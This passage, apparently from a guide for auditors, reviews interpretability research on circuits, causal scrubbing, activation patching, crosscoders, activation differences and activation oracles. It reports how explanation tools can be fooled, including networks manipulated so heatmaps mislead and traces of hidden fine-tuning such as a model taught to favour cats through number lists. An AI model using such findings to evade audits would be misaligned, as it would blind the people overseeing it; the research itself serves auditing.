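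Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. They believed that two attention heads checked for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and for an opening bracket at the start, while a third head checked that no bracket closed before it had opened. They also made more detailed claims about where these heads got their information. They scored performance on a scale where 100 per cent is the original network's error and 0 is its error when the right answers are shuffled. When they tested the claim about what the heads do together with the details for the first two, the network recovered 88 per cent of its performance. With the details for the third head instead, it recovered 84 per cent, and with both sets of details, 72 per cent. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements (the last one mixed activations from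 up to 51 inputs in a single run), so each error in the hypothesis has more chances to reduce performance.

In their other test, they found less support for the familiar explanation that a two-component circuit continues repeated sequences such as A B C A B. In a two-layer language model, a hypothesis of this kind recovered only 35 per cent of performance on text where such repetition helps. It recovered 86 per cent after the researchers let the later component compare three consecutive tokens, added further paths for information and made special allowances for three heads in the first layer.

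A low score is therefore good evidence that a hypothesis is wrong or incomplete, but a high score can be misleading. Causal scrubbing can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data, such as sex and hours in the example of networks A and B. Swapping in somebody who works the same hours never changes the sex, so the hypothesis that a unit detects hours scores well even if the unit detects sex. The method also needs suitable replacements, which don't exist if only one applicant has some combination of properties.

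Leaving part of a mechanism out of the hypothesis can even improve the score. Some networks have components that suppress a rule of thumb when it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always applies, suppression only does harm. If the hypothesis omits those components, the test scrambles them, which can make the rule look more effective than it is. Correlated errors can have a similar effect. If two signals each have a variance of 1 and always rise and fall in step, their sum has a variance of 4. Drawing them from two unrelated prompts reduces it to 2, and if the variation was hurting the network, the scrubbed version does better. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis wherever they change the result most.

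Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, wrote in a later comment on the Redwood Research post that he still considered it the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers. He also thought that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy, and said the poor scores were part of why the team gave up interpretability a few months later. He would now judge work on a model's internals by whether it helps with some practical task. Another commenter replied that the method had worked decently on many tiny models and that, for instance, an explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic had held up well. The two views are compatible, and neither gives an auditor much reason to expect a faithful explanation of a large model.

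### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits, and many search methods use them to decide which connections to keep. This only works if better circuits get better scores. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit keeps more of the network and would usually match it better for that reason alone.

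They used 14 tasks. Four are language model tasks whose circuits people had already worked out by hand: completing a sentence with the right name, naming a later year, filling in Python documentation and predicting the letters of an acronym. The other ten use networks from InterpBench.

For each circuit, Geng and colleagues computed the faithfulness score $F$ on 100 prompts. On 100 different prompts, they measured $Q$, the percentage of answers on which the circuit's top choice matches the full network's, mistakes included. (For the task with years, any later year counts as right.) In each pair, the circuit with the higher $Q$ is the better one, $B$, and the other is the worse one, $W$. A misranking is a pair with

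$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F_a(W) > F_a(B)$$

To rule out the search method as the cause of misranking, Geng and colleagues first edited known circuits by hand, replacing some components with the same number from outside. With donor activations, the worse of two edited circuits still got the better score in 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of pairs on the language-model tasks and in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent on the InterpBench tasks. On the task with years, the rate was 4.4 per cent with donors and 53.4 per cent with zeros, which is no better than chance. But when they compared the published name-completion circuit with edited versions of it, zeros led to misranking in 3.9 per cent of pairs and averages in 33.9 per cent.

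They then ran four search methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method returned. Gupta and colleagues had tested the same methods on InterpBench. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks.

| Search method | Donor activations | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| Integrated attribution patching | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
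| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

With donor activations, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, compared with 37.6 to 44.1 per cent with zeros. Changing the score's formula made little difference. Across the four methods, KL divergence misranked 18.0 per cent of pairs with donor activations, while two scores based on the gap between right and wrong answers misranked 16.4 and 17.6 per cent. All three scores were wrong together in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, so their agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

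### How serious the misrankings are

Most of the misrankings with donors are tiny. Among the circuits from the search methods, the median loss in $Q$ was 0.67 percentage points on the language-model tasks. On three of those four tasks, 100 prompts with three donors each give 300 answers per circuit, so 0.67 points is two answers. Only 36 of the 959 misrankings involved a loss of five points or more. Geng and colleagues set no minimum gap when they counted, and they measured $F$ and $Q$ on different prompts. $F$ and $Q$ would often rank two equally good circuits in opposite orders by chance, and some of the 13.2 to 24.4 per cent must be such pairs.

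The two measures can also rank circuits differently. Suppose the full network gives "Mary" 0.52 and "John" 0.48. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.90 and 0.10. The first has a KL divergence of 0.002 but the wrong top answer, while the second has a divergence of 0.47 and the right one. If this happened on every prompt, it would count as a misranking because $F$ ranks the first circuit higher and $Q$ the second, even though the first is plainly closer to what the network does. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the measures can differ in this way, and say they wanted to know whether it leads to real losses in practice.

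A deeper problem is that measuring $Q$ also requires an intervention. A circuit can't run unless something replaces the missing signals, and Geng and colleagues always used donors when they measured $Q$. A difference in replacement therefore can't explain why $F$ and $Q$ disagree when $F$ is also measured with donors, but it could when $F$ is measured with zeros. Some of the misranking in the last column of the table may show only that circuits rank differently with zeros than with donors, without settling which ranking is right.

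In the InterpBench networks, researchers know the right circuit independently of $Q$. Geng and colleagues took one of these networks and replaced about three-quarters of the known circuit's 111 connections with others. The 30 altered circuits matched the network's answers only 11 per cent of the time on average, compared with 99.9 per cent for the known circuit. Yet all 30 scored higher than the known circuit when activations were replaced with zeros, while none did when donor activations were used. Across all the edits to this circuit, the worse circuit scored higher with zeros in 129 of 180 comparisons. The standard used to judge the circuits is unlikely to explain this, and an auditor should probably not accept a faithfulness score that rests on zeros alone.

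### Restoring the original signals

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. The replacements change the inputs of the retained components, so the score partly measures how well a circuit tolerates the replacements. In the earlier example, replacing $b = 5$ with zero switches off a unit in a good circuit, so a worse circuit that doesn't need $b$ could score higher.

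If this is the cause, restoring some of the original signals should correct the ranking. The test used 100 misranked pairs from the search methods' circuits, covering all 14 tasks. Half came from tests with donors, a quarter from tests with averages, and a quarter from tests with zeros. In each pair, the worse circuit had to lose at least 0.5 percentage points of $Q$, and the score had to rank it higher on both sets of prompts. These criteria excluded the closest calls, and the average loss was 3.36 points.

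For each pair, a program picked some of the components that receive excluded signals and restored those signals to their values in the unaltered network. It tried ten random selections at each of five sizes, from 80 per cent of these components down to 5 per cent. The circuits and the other replacements stayed the same. A pair counted as repaired if a selection led the score to rank the better circuit above the other on the first set of prompts and did so again on the second.

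The search repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 from tests with donors. It repaired 60 of the 96 at the smallest size. In those cases the first successful selection typically restored the inputs of a single component, with 17 connections.

This result is less conclusive than it seems because the search had up to 50 attempts at each pair. If each random selection had a 10 per cent chance of reversing the order of two circuits, and the attempts were independent, at least one of 50 would succeed 99.5 per cent of the time. Testing on a second set of prompts doesn't solve this, because a selection that reverses the order by luck on one set may well do so on the other. Geng and colleagues didn't run matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same search to 100 pairs that the score already ranks correctly. If the search could reverse most of those, the 96 repairs would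 show only that rankings are easy to change.

Even on that reading, the result matters to anyone who relies on the rankings, because restoring a few signals often changed which of two circuits looked more faithful. Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a new score. The restored signals might give a circuit information it couldn't have computed itself, and they say nobody yet knows how to isolate a circuit without distorting its inputs.

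### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Even a score that always ranked the better circuit higher would leave ties. Méloux and co-authors reported in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that incompatible explanations can pass the same strict causal tests. *How far can observation take us* repeats part of this work on a network small enough for a program to try every possible circuit. The network has two hidden layers of two units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

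Several circuits gave the right answer on all four possible inputs. Many of them were not contained in one another, so they weren't just one circuit with redundant connections added. Choosing the smallest didn't single out one circuit, because different circuits had the same number of connections. The two best circuits also remained practically tied on harder inputs, both when the experimenters added noise and when they multiplied an input by ten. For a second network, trained almost without noise, the tests did separate the leading circuits, but one performed better with noise and the other with inputs far from the training data.

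*Poking and editing the circuits* tested each of the two tied circuits by making the same change to a unit in the circuit and in the full network, then comparing how their outputs moved. For changes within the unit's normal range, one circuit predicted the full network slightly better than the other. Extreme changes didn't help, because nearly every circuit passed. The units' outputs level off at large values, which probably hid any differences. Extreme changes to units outside the circuits altered the full network's output, although both circuits imply that those units are irrelevant. Even though the network had only four hidden units, the experimenters were not convinced that they had found the right circuit.

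Circuits from larger models fit the ideal of a circuit even less closely. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to six published circuits. The two from synthetic networks fitted the ideal well, but the four found in trained models did not strictly meet it. Removing a fifth of the connections from two of the six had little effect on how well they matched the model, so those two contained unnecessary parts.

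The reported circuit also depends on choices unrelated to the network. Sheng and Fu (2026, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*) trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. A simple task might be to prove "p and q" from proofs of p and q, and a combined task might be to prove "(p and q) or r". They then asked whether an ordinary network and one with three-quarters of its weights set to zero had the same circuit for a task.

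The answer changed with the method of comparison. When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections, the two circuits had little in common, sometimes hardly more than random ones would. When they compared the ten highest-scored attention heads, the overlap was high. But many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule determined which of them made the top ten. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. A fixed rule could create overlap by itself. For example, if 100 heads tie in both networks and the rule selects the ten with the lowest index numbers, the two lists are identical. Ten chosen at random in each network would have one head in common on average.

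Some of their other findings were more robust. They trained networks further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, from several starting points. The networks' ranking by circuit size stayed the same when they extracted the circuits again or represented the attention heads differently. They also removed from a sparse network the components that belonged to the circuit for a combined proof but not to the circuits for its simple steps. The network got worse at combined proofs but stayed almost as good at simple ones. This kind of claim is more useful to an auditor than a picture of the circuit, because it predicts a particular failure that she can check for.

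If the bank says the retrained network "uses the same circuit" as the old one, the regulator should ask how the bank extracted both circuits, whether it compared components or connections, and how it handled ties.

### Patching a direction in the activations

Networks often spread a variable over many units, so an analyst may claim that the bank's network stores sex along a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a fixed combination of units. To test this, he takes one applicant's activations and replaces only the part along that direction with the corresponding part from an applicant of the other sex. If the score changes as it would if the first applicant's sex were different, the network seems to store sex along that direction. Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training them so that these replacements produce the expected changes.

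Makelov, Lange and colleagues argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that this test can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a layer has two units. The first equals $s$, which is 0 for one sex and 1 for the other, but no later layer uses this unit. The second adds directly to the score, but is 0 for every real applicant. Neither unit affects how the network treats men and women.

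Now take the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the two units equally. An applicant with $s = 0$ has activations (0, 0), and one with $s = 1$ has (1, 0). Along $v$, these measure 0 and $1/\sqrt{2}$. Replacing the first value with the second gives

$$(0, 0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The second unit is now 0.5, a value it has for no real applicant, and the score rises by 0.5. The analyst wrongly concludes that the network uses sex at this point. If he replaces both units completely with the other applicant's activations, (1, 0), the score doesn't change. His patch opened a route to the output that the network never otherwise uses. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway, and they reported cases in language models, both in the name-completion task and in the recall of facts.

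Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 reply. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would find natural and want to keep. Checks based on it could therefore reject good explanations. They attributed the illusions found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested the directions.

One layer may write a variable along one direction while the next layer reads it along another. Even a correct direction can then include a part that later layers ignore, so finding such a part isn't enough to dismiss an explanation. In the two-unit example, a unit takes a value it never normally has, and replacing the whole layer has no effect. An analyst can check for both signs of trouble in a real network. If replacing the layer leaves the score the same, the claim that the network uses sex at that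 layer is in doubt. A changed score is weaker evidence for the claim, because replacing a whole layer also changes everything else stored there, and the cause could be hours, schooling or anything else that differs between the two applicants.

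## Comparing explanations before and after a network changes

An intervention tests an explanation of one network. Suppose the bank also gives the regulator last year's network as a reference model. She can run both versions on the same applicants, apply the same interpreter to each version, and check whether the explanation changed when the behaviour did.

| | Explanation stays the same | Explanation changes |
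|---|---|---|
| Behaviour stays the same | Probably nothing important changed. But the interpreter may be insensitive, or the test records may not bring out the difference. | The new explanation may be wrong, or the network may reach the same answers in a new way. |
| Behaviour changes | The interpreter may have missed the change, or the change may be of a kind that the explanation doesn't cover. | The explanation may be tracking the change, but it could still describe the new network wrongly. |

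If a network's behaviour and its explanation both stay the same, that is reassuring only if the interpreter has detected changes in other tests. It isn't always a failure when the behaviour changes and the explanation doesn't. For example, if the bank lowers the constant in the network's final sum, every score falls, but the relative sizes of the slopes stay the same, so a heatmap of them should too. Tests that randomise a network's parameters belong in the bottom row because they are designed to change its behaviour.

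The regulator should compare the two networks' decisions applicant by applicant to check whether the behaviour stayed the same, since equally accurate networks can still reach different decisions for many applicants.

### Four deletion curves

The hardest case to interpret is a changed explanation for unchanged behaviour. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that heatmaps can change across a whole validation set while accuracy drops by only about two percentage points. To find out whether the network's reasoning had changed as well, they deleted pixels and measured the effect:

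1. Rank the pixels of a photograph by their scores in the old network's heatmap.
2. Delete the pixels in that order, a few at a time, and record how far the old network's confidence in its prediction has fallen after each step. Do the same with the new network.
3. Repeat the deletions on both networks in the order given by the new network's heatmap.
4. Repeat them in a random order as a control.

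The two heatmaps and two networks give four curves. Each curve plots the average fall in confidence so far, so a higher curve means that the pixels removed first were more important. If confidence starts at 0.90 and drops to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30, the falls are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60, and their average is 0.47.

The invented numbers below show what the regulator should expect in two situations. Each cell gives the average fall for the old network, then the new one.

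| Order of deletion | The reasoning changed | The new heatmap is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old heatmap | 0.47 / 0.14 | 0.47 / 0.46 |
| New heatmap | 0.15 / 0.47 | 0.08 / 0.08 |
| Random | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.12 / 0.12 |

If the network's reasoning changed, each heatmap is best at marking the pixels that matter to the network it was made from. If only the heatmap changed, the old heatmap still marks the pixels that matter to both networks.

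Heo and colleagues found the second pattern using GradCAM heatmaps for DenseNet121, an image network, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The old heatmap gave almost identical curves on the two networks, while the new heatmap did worse than random order on both. They concluded that the new heatmap was wrong and that the network's reasoning had changed little.

The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger. A heatmap that does worse than chance on its own network has failed to show which pixels that network relies on. The matching curves for the old heatmap show that both networks depend on the same pixels, but the networks could process those pixels differently. Heo and colleagues also reported these curves for only one altered network.

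### The trouble with deleted pixels

Painting over many pixels in a photograph may lower a network's confidence because the result is unlike anything it saw in training, not because the missing pixels mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. The altered photographs therefore kept most of the information needed for the task, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from how unfamiliar they were.

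They also built a small dataset with 16 features, of which only 4 carried information about the label, and deleted the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this worst possible ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until the deletions reached the four informative features.

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining a network from scratch after each round of pixel deletions. In this test, on large sets of photographs, heatmaps from plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels. A later paper, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the test.

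Retraining is also a poor way to compare two particular networks, because it replaces both. Of networks A and B, one uses only sex and the other only hours, and these two fields always go together in the records. If the regulator deletes the sex field and retrains, the new network can learn to use hours and do just as well. Her result would show that the sex field was redundant in the data, but not which network had used it.

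In the four-curve test, the objection affects the height of each curve more than the comparison between old and new heatmaps, because every order deletes the same number of pixels, and the two networks are closely related and probably react to strange images in similar ways. The comparison with random order is less reliable. GradCAM scores whole regions, so its order tends to remove large patches, while random deletions can leave holes all over the image and may do more damage for that reason alone. However, the old heatmap also came from GradCAM, and it did much better than the new one on both networks.

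### How much change is ordinary

Suppose the regulator compares the bank's old and new heatmaps for 10,000 applicants and finds an average rank correlation of 0.30. The two networks make the same decision for 99 per cent of the applicants. She can't tell whether 0.30 is unusually low until she knows how much the heatmaps change in ordinary retraining.

To find out, the bank could train 20 more networks by its usual method, with different random starting values and the latest year's records. If each of these also agrees with last year's network on about 99 per cent of decisions, and their heatmaps have correlations of 0.85 to 0.95 with last year's, then the submitted network's correlation of 0.30 is far outside the ordinary range. None of the 20 has a correlation that low, so the counting formula for random networks gives $p = (1+0)/(20+1)$, or 0.048.

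If ordinary retraining gave correlations of 0.20 to 0.60 instead, a correlation of 0.30 would be unremarkable. Such a wide range could easily occur with an unstable interpreter, such as a plain gradient heatmap.

The range must also come from comparable changes. If the bank says it added a field for rent payments this year, the 20 networks need that field too.

She should also check the individual results behind the averages. The average correlation would be 0.30 if every applicant's heatmap had a correlation of 0.30, but also if a third of applicants had 0.90 and the rest had zero. If most of the applicants with zero were women, she would know to examine the women's heatmaps next. The 1 per cent of decisions that changed covers 100 applicants. If 90 of them are women whom the old network accepted and the new one rejects, the behaviour has changed in a way that matters to her.

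A correlation outside the ordinary range shows only that something unusual happened. A researcher would still need a deletion test or another intervention to tell whether the heatmap or the network's reasoning had changed.

### One dictionary for two language models

With language models, researchers often compare internal features instead of heatmaps. They call this model diffing. If they trained a separate SAE on each model, they would get two dictionaries and then have to work out which entries corresponded. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. It reconstructs their activations as

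$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

plus a constant for each model. Here "base" is a model before fine-tuning (further training on more specialised data) and "chat" is the same model after fine-tuning to hold conversations. The number $f_j(x)$ measures how active feature $j$ is on a text, and it is the same for both models. Only the directions $d_j$ differ.

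If a feature's base direction has a length of almost zero, the base model seems not to have that feature. Researchers measure this with

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

A feature with equal lengths in both models scores 0.5. One with a length of 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model scores 0.975. Features that score above 0.9 count as "chat-only".

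Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of these chat-only features are false. The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse by adding the penalty $f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$ to the training loss for each feature, which can produce two kinds of error.

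One is complete shrinkage, which makes a feature look new although the base model has it. Suppose a feature is strong in the chat model and weak in the base model. If keeping its base direction would reduce the reconstruction error by 0.01 but add 0.02 to the penalty, training shrinks that direction to zero.

The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features, one for each model. If the concept has an activation of 3 and its direction has a length of 1 in both models, a shared feature adds $3 \times (1+1) = 6$ to the penalty. Two separate features also add $3 + 3 = 6$, so the penalty does not steer training toward the shared feature.

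To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a supposed chat-only feature and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2$$

They divide this by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They also calculate the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. A shrunken feature appears in the missed part, and a decoupled feature appears in the reconstruction.

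Their fix, the BatchTopK crosscoder, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit. It keeps only the most active features, up to a set average number per text. It doesn't penalise the length of a direction, and a concept split in two counts as two features towards the limit.

On the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, the original crosscoder yielded 3,176 apparent chat-only features, most of which failed the ratio test. The BatchTopK version yielded fewer, and most of them passed. One of these was active when a user stated something false, and several others related to refusing requests.

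To test whether the features mattered, Minder and colleagues then added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's normal output. They ranked the top 3,176 features of the BatchTopK crosscoder by $\Delta_j$. Near the start of a response, adding the upper half closed 50 per cent of the gap, and adding the lower half 6 per cent. In the original crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower.

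An auditor would still get only a partial list of differences. Over full responses, all the features together closed 59 per cent of the gap, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active on different inputs. For example, if both versions of a lender's language model have a feature for sex, fine-tuning could make that feature active on many more applications without making it look new.

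The two models don't need to be related. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Qwen and Llama, two families of language models from different companies, using a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model. One feature found only in the Qwen model controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and one found only in the Llama model controls agreement with narratives of American exceptionalism.

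### Subtracting one set of activations from another

A simpler comparison doesn't require a dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in a middle layer:

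$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right)$$

They turned this difference into words with Patchscopes. For one model, which had learned to favour cats from training data that contained only lists of numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests, which exaggerated the effects of the fine-tuning.

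To measure how useful this was, they gave the results to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to both models. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. The best agent without the activation differences did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. Identifying the finer details was much harder. The agent with the differences scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30 per cent of the models, compared with 1 per cent for the other agent.

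In tests on models that had learned false facts, the agent did about as well when these models were compared with the original base model as when they were compared with the chat model from just before the last fine-tuning.

But the strong traces seem to come from overfitting to a narrow topic. When the researchers restored the base model's activations along the average difference, the fine-tuned models did worse on their own training data, and two of the three models tested did better on unrelated text. General training for conversation left little or no trace. When the researchers mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5. Finding no trace is therefore weak evidence that the network did not change.

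An average can also hide changes that cancel out. If retraining the bank's network moved women's activations by +1 along some direction and men's by −1, the average difference over equal numbers of women and men would be zero. The regulator should calculate the average difference for each group separately.

### Testing whether two networks share an interpretation

Crosscoders and activation differences produce lists of things that changed. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without trying to say what the algorithm is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. Their test, called Congruity, approximates this by comparing variants of each network:

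1. Find the components of each network that don't affect the task, and alter them to create variants. The variants should all have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Take two variants of the first network and one of the second. Measure the distance between any two by how badly a linear function of one network's activations predicts the other's.
3. Score 1 if the first network's variant is at least as close to its sibling as to the second network's variant, and 0 otherwise.
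4. Do the same starting from the second network, and add the two scores.
5. Repeat for $n$ rounds. If $s$ is the total, the result is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the networks use the same algorithm, the sibling should be closer about half the time. In 10 rounds, or 20 comparisons, $s$ would be about 10 and congruity about 1. If the sibling is closer in 18 of the 20, congruity is $1 - |1.8 - 1| = 0.2$.

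Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose mechanisms were known. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and used the method of Gupta and colleagues to train 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so accuracy could barely distinguish them. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

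They then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on the familiar task of completing a sentence with "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in one family also share much of their design and training, which could by itself make their activations similar. Two of the smaller Pythia models matched a GPT-2 model better than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't explain why.

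The test doesn't require a description of the algorithm, but it still depends on identifying the circuit correctly. For the language models, the researchers made variants by altering components that earlier studies had placed outside the circuit. If those studies missed a component, altering it might change the algorithm, and the variants would no longer have the same interpretation as the original.

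Sun and Toneva also prove limits in both directions. If two interpretations are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, then

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{d - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{L + 1}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the networks' activations, $\Delta$ limits the difference between their outputs, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ measure how far each network's activations depart from a simple linear relation to its outputs. $L$ limits how much a small change in the circuit can alter those activations. With $d = 0.8$, deductions of 0.2 in total and $L = 2$, the interpretations must be at least 0.2 apart. The limit in the other direction is weak when very different networks can implement the same interpretation, because similar activations then prove little. Both limits rest on assumptions that an auditor would find hard to check, such as that activations contain enough information to recover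 the relevant differences between circuits.

Congruity's result also depends on which records the regulator uses. If sex and hours always go together in those records, network A's stored value for sex would perfectly predict network B's stored value for hours, and Congruity could classify the two networks as equivalent. The regulator would need to include records in which sex and hours don't go together.

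### When there is no earlier network

Most auditors receive only the finished network. Heo and colleagues point out that a regulator can't compare its explanation with the original model's unless she has access to that model or the training data, which owners typically don't disclose.

| What the regulator gets | What she can do |
|---|---|
| The submitted network only | Compare its heatmap with random order, and test the network by intervention |
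| An earlier network as well | Compare explanations, draw all four deletion curves, and compare activations |
| An earlier network and several ordinary retrainings | Judge whether a change is larger than usual |
| The training data and code | Train her own reference networks and find the ordinary range herself |

The regulator could still run part of the four-curve test with only the submitted network. She could find that the new heatmap did worse than random order on that network, but she couldn't conclude that the reasoning had stayed the same, because that depends on curves from the old network.

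If a language model was built on a public base model, she may be able to download the reference. The bank's network has no public base model, so she would need the bank to keep its old versions. A law could require lenders to deposit each version and a record of its data and code with an independent body before using that version. The body could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any later substitution.

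If she trained her own references from the bank's data and code, she would depend much less on the bank's old files, but she would have to trust that the bank had supplied the data it really used. She would also need to audit any reference, because if last year's network already relied on sex, this year's could match it on every test and still be illegal.

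## Interpreters that describe activations in words

Patchscopes produces a few words from a model's activations, and a crosscoder produces a list of features that the auditor still has to interpret. Two newer kinds of interpreter write whole sentences. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, and a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes them without a question. Both are language models, so they are easy to use, but they can write a convincing sentence that is wrong.

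Suppose the bank has a chatbot that advises applicants, and the regulator wants to know why it steered one woman towards a smaller loan. The regulator could ask an activation oracle whether the chatbot's activations represent the applicant as a woman. Even a correct "yes" wouldn't show whether the applicant's sex changed the advice.

### Training an oracle to answer questions

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to accept activations as part of their input. An auditor uses an oracle in four steps:

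1. Run the target model (the one under study) on a text and save one layer's activations at one or more tokens.
2. Write a question for the oracle, preceded by the layer's number and a placeholder token for each saved activation.
3. After the oracle's second layer, add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle finish its calculation and write an answer.

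If $h$ is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and $v$ is the saved one, the result of step 3 is

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

For example, if $h = (5, 0)$ and $v = (30, 40)$, the saved activation $v$ has length 50. The formula shrinks it to $(3, 4)$, which has the same length as $h$. Adding this to $h$ gives $(8, 4)$. This rescaling lets one oracle read activations of very different sizes.

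The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle receives activations from a conversation and answers questions about the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the conversation starts. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, it receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts the text just before or after them. Any text can supply these examples. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

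### Training a description to carry the activation

Most of an oracle's question-answering data must come from cases where researchers already know the answer. To avoid this restriction, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. The verbaliser turns one activation $h$ into a text $z$ of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Anthropic, in *Natural language autoencoders*, calls this a round trip. Training minimises the average squared error

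$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $R$ is the reconstructor. To report the quality of an NLA, the researchers divide this error by the error from always guessing the average activation, and subtract the result from 1. If the two errors are 0.12 and 0.40, the NLA explains $1 - 0.12/0.40$, or 70 per cent, of the variance.

Both models start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the first stage of training teaches it a style. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists. After this stage, the NLA typically explains 30 to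 40 per cent of the variance in the activations.

Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that help the reconstructor, and the reconstructor trains on the new descriptions. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80 per cent. But Claude wrote its lists without seeing any activations, so every NLA begins by imitating plausible guesses about what a model is doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this adds unknown biases.

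### How a fluent answer can be wrong

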